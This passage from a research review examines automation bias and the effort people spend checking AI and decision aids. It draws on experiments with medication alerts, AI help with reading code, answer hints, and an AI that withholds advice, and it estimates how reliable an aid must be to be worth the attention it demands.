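Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, in which people made errors with automation they could have checked. They rated how demanding it was to check the automation in each task, which they called verification complexity. They found overreliance in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and checking was complex. However, few of the studies reported whether overreliance was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so the review is better evidence that overreliance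 occurs in single tasks than of how common it is.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured checking directly. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe lists of medicines for fictional patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference, and they had no time limit or competing task. In some scenarios, the prescribing system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others, it missed the danger and usually gave a false warning about a safe medicine instead.

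| | No aid | Correct aid | Incorrect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the dangerous medicine | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| Share of time spent on the reference | 34% | 18% | 27% |

The last row covers only scenarios in which students opened the reference at least once. The aid reduced the time they spent checking, but when it missed the danger, few looked up the medicine that mattered. Of those who did, 46% still prescribed it, compared with 35% of those without an aid. Some students may have read the warning without taking it in.

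On the dangerous medicine, a correct aid prevented errors in 39% of scenarios and an incorrect one added errors in 30%, so by a rough estimate the aid would break even if it were correct in about 44% of scenarios. But students also wrongly left out the safe medicine in 65% of the scenarios with a false warning. If unaided students would never have done so, and both errors count equally, the break-even point rises to about 71%. Prescribing a dangerous medicine may, however, be much worse than leaving out a safe one. Both estimates also assume that the aid's overall reliability would not change how students respond to correct or incorrect advice.

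Some scenarios had three medicines and others had eight. Students found the longer scenarios more demanding and spent 20% of their time on the reference, compared with 34% in the shorter ones. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the original report of the experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected overreliance errors. If we count only the dangerous medicine, the break-even reliability is 47% for the short lists and 41% for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

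Dual-task experiments need a single-task condition with the same aid. Without one, researchers may blame the second task for overreliance that would have occurred anyway.

### Felt load and measured load

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used a second task to measure how much attention people had left. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower presses suggest the reading is taking more attention. After each piece of code, students answered a four-question quiz without the AI.

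| Part of the experiment | How much slower students responded with AI |
|---|---|
| Reading and quiz together | 11.2% |
| Reading the code | 12.7% |
| Taking the quiz afterwards | 6.9% |
| Short code (about 30 lines) | 8.9% |
| Medium code (about 45 lines) | 15.2% |
| Long code (about 70 lines) | 9.5% |

The students' ratings of workload and difficulty didn't differ significantly with and without AI. They seem not to have noticed the extra load, though a study of 20 people could miss a small change in ratings. Their quiz scores were almost identical (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without), but were too close to the maximum to show much benefit.

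The extra load was about the same for short and long code. The larger figure for medium code came mainly from unusually fast responses without AI. White and colleagues conclude that most of the extra load comes from using the tool, whatever the task. Students had to write questions, read the answers and compare them with code on another screen. The researchers excluded button presses made while students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the result.

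If an aid takes the same effort to use as tasks get harder, it should become more worthwhile wherever its benefit grows. This experiment couldn't test that, because the quizzes left little room for improvement and longer code isn't necessarily harder to understand.

Students who had used the AI responded more slowly during the quiz, when they no longer had it. White and colleagues suggest that these students understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. An experiment that scores only the period of assistance would miss this effect.

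The study may understate how much effort AI can save. Students had to read for at least two and a half to three and a half minutes, depending on the length of the code, which limited how early they could finish. The button measures load at each moment, and a tool that makes each minute more demanding could still reduce total effort if the work takes fewer minutes. An assistant built into the programming software might also demand less attention than one on a separate screen.

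Workload ratings can also fall when an aid does harm. The 2026 article *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians who worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. They reported less mental burden and more confidence even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The vehicle study's 57% break-even point for workload also comes from ratings, so it may not be where the aid starts to free attention for other work.

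### Hints that make an answer easier to check

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested hints on questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure about. The questions ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. Before answering, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without hints and 37.7% for the model alone.

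Hints raised accuracy by 17 points when the model's main answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was five points higher with hints, though that difference could be chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only moderately good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

After reading through individual questions, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues concluded that hints help when they make the right answer easier to verify. For example, someone who missed a detail in a long story can find it quickly once a hint suggests what to look for. An almost correct answer can also help if the mistake is easy to fix. But on tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong hint instead of working through the problem.

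This fits the formula for checking time, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers interpreted small groups of questions after seeing the results, and they didn't measure how much effort checking took. Ten of the 24 questions on which hints led people to the right answer were about long texts, but so were seven of the 20 on which people failed to use a correct hint.

On these questions the model was more accurate than unaided people, so even always accepting its answers would have helped on average. The gain therefore doesn't show that every AI that is right 38% of the time is useful.

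### Withholding advice

Another way to reduce the attention an aid requires is to have it give less advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice every time, while for the other the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

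Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, withholding advice reduced the burden they reported afterwards from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. For everyone else, burden stayed at 2.81. People who are less confident in their skills may find a missing recommendation no easier to deal with than one they have to evaluate.

The experts also accepted more of the advice on the last two decisions (53%, against 38%), while the others accepted slightly less. But the researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference must have another explanation.

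The experiment also doesn't isolate the effort of reading advice. When the AI withheld advice from one group, it recommended a particular good option to the other group, even if the person had already chosen a different good option. Some of the extra burden may therefore have come from resolving disagreements that didn't affect the quality of the decision.

All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would make a weak aid worth having. In principle, withholding advice could help. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, defers to the aid in half of cases, and is two percentage points less accurate whenever advice appears. The aid is right 80% of the time on half the cases and 60% of the time on the other half. If it always gives advice, the person's accuracy falls to 68%. If it stays silent on the half where it does worse, their accuracy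 rises to 71.5%. A real aid would have to recognise which cases it does worse on.

### From load to break-even

None of the three 2026 studies varied how often the AI was right, so none can show how often it must be right before its help outweighs the attention it demands. An 11% slower response to a vibration also doesn't mean an 11-point loss on any outcome people care about.

Researchers could connect the two by measuring how much performance on a real second task falls as button presses slow down. Suppose each 1% of slowing corresponded to a loss of 0.2 points on that task. The 11.2% slowing that White and colleagues found would then mean a loss of about 2.2 points. For someone who defers in half of cases, that would raise break-even by about 4.5 percentage points.

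In the last of their studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand. Researchers could use a similar method to put a price on the effort of using an aid and compare that price with the value of a correct answer.

The workload experiment proposed earlier could also vary how easily people can check the aid. At each reliability, one version would point to the evidence for its answer and another would give only the answer. The experimenters would record when people checked the advice, how long checking took, and how they scored on both tasks. If the effort of checking matters as much as these studies suggest, a heavier second task should lower the break-even point more for the version that is easy to check, and might even raise it for the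 other.
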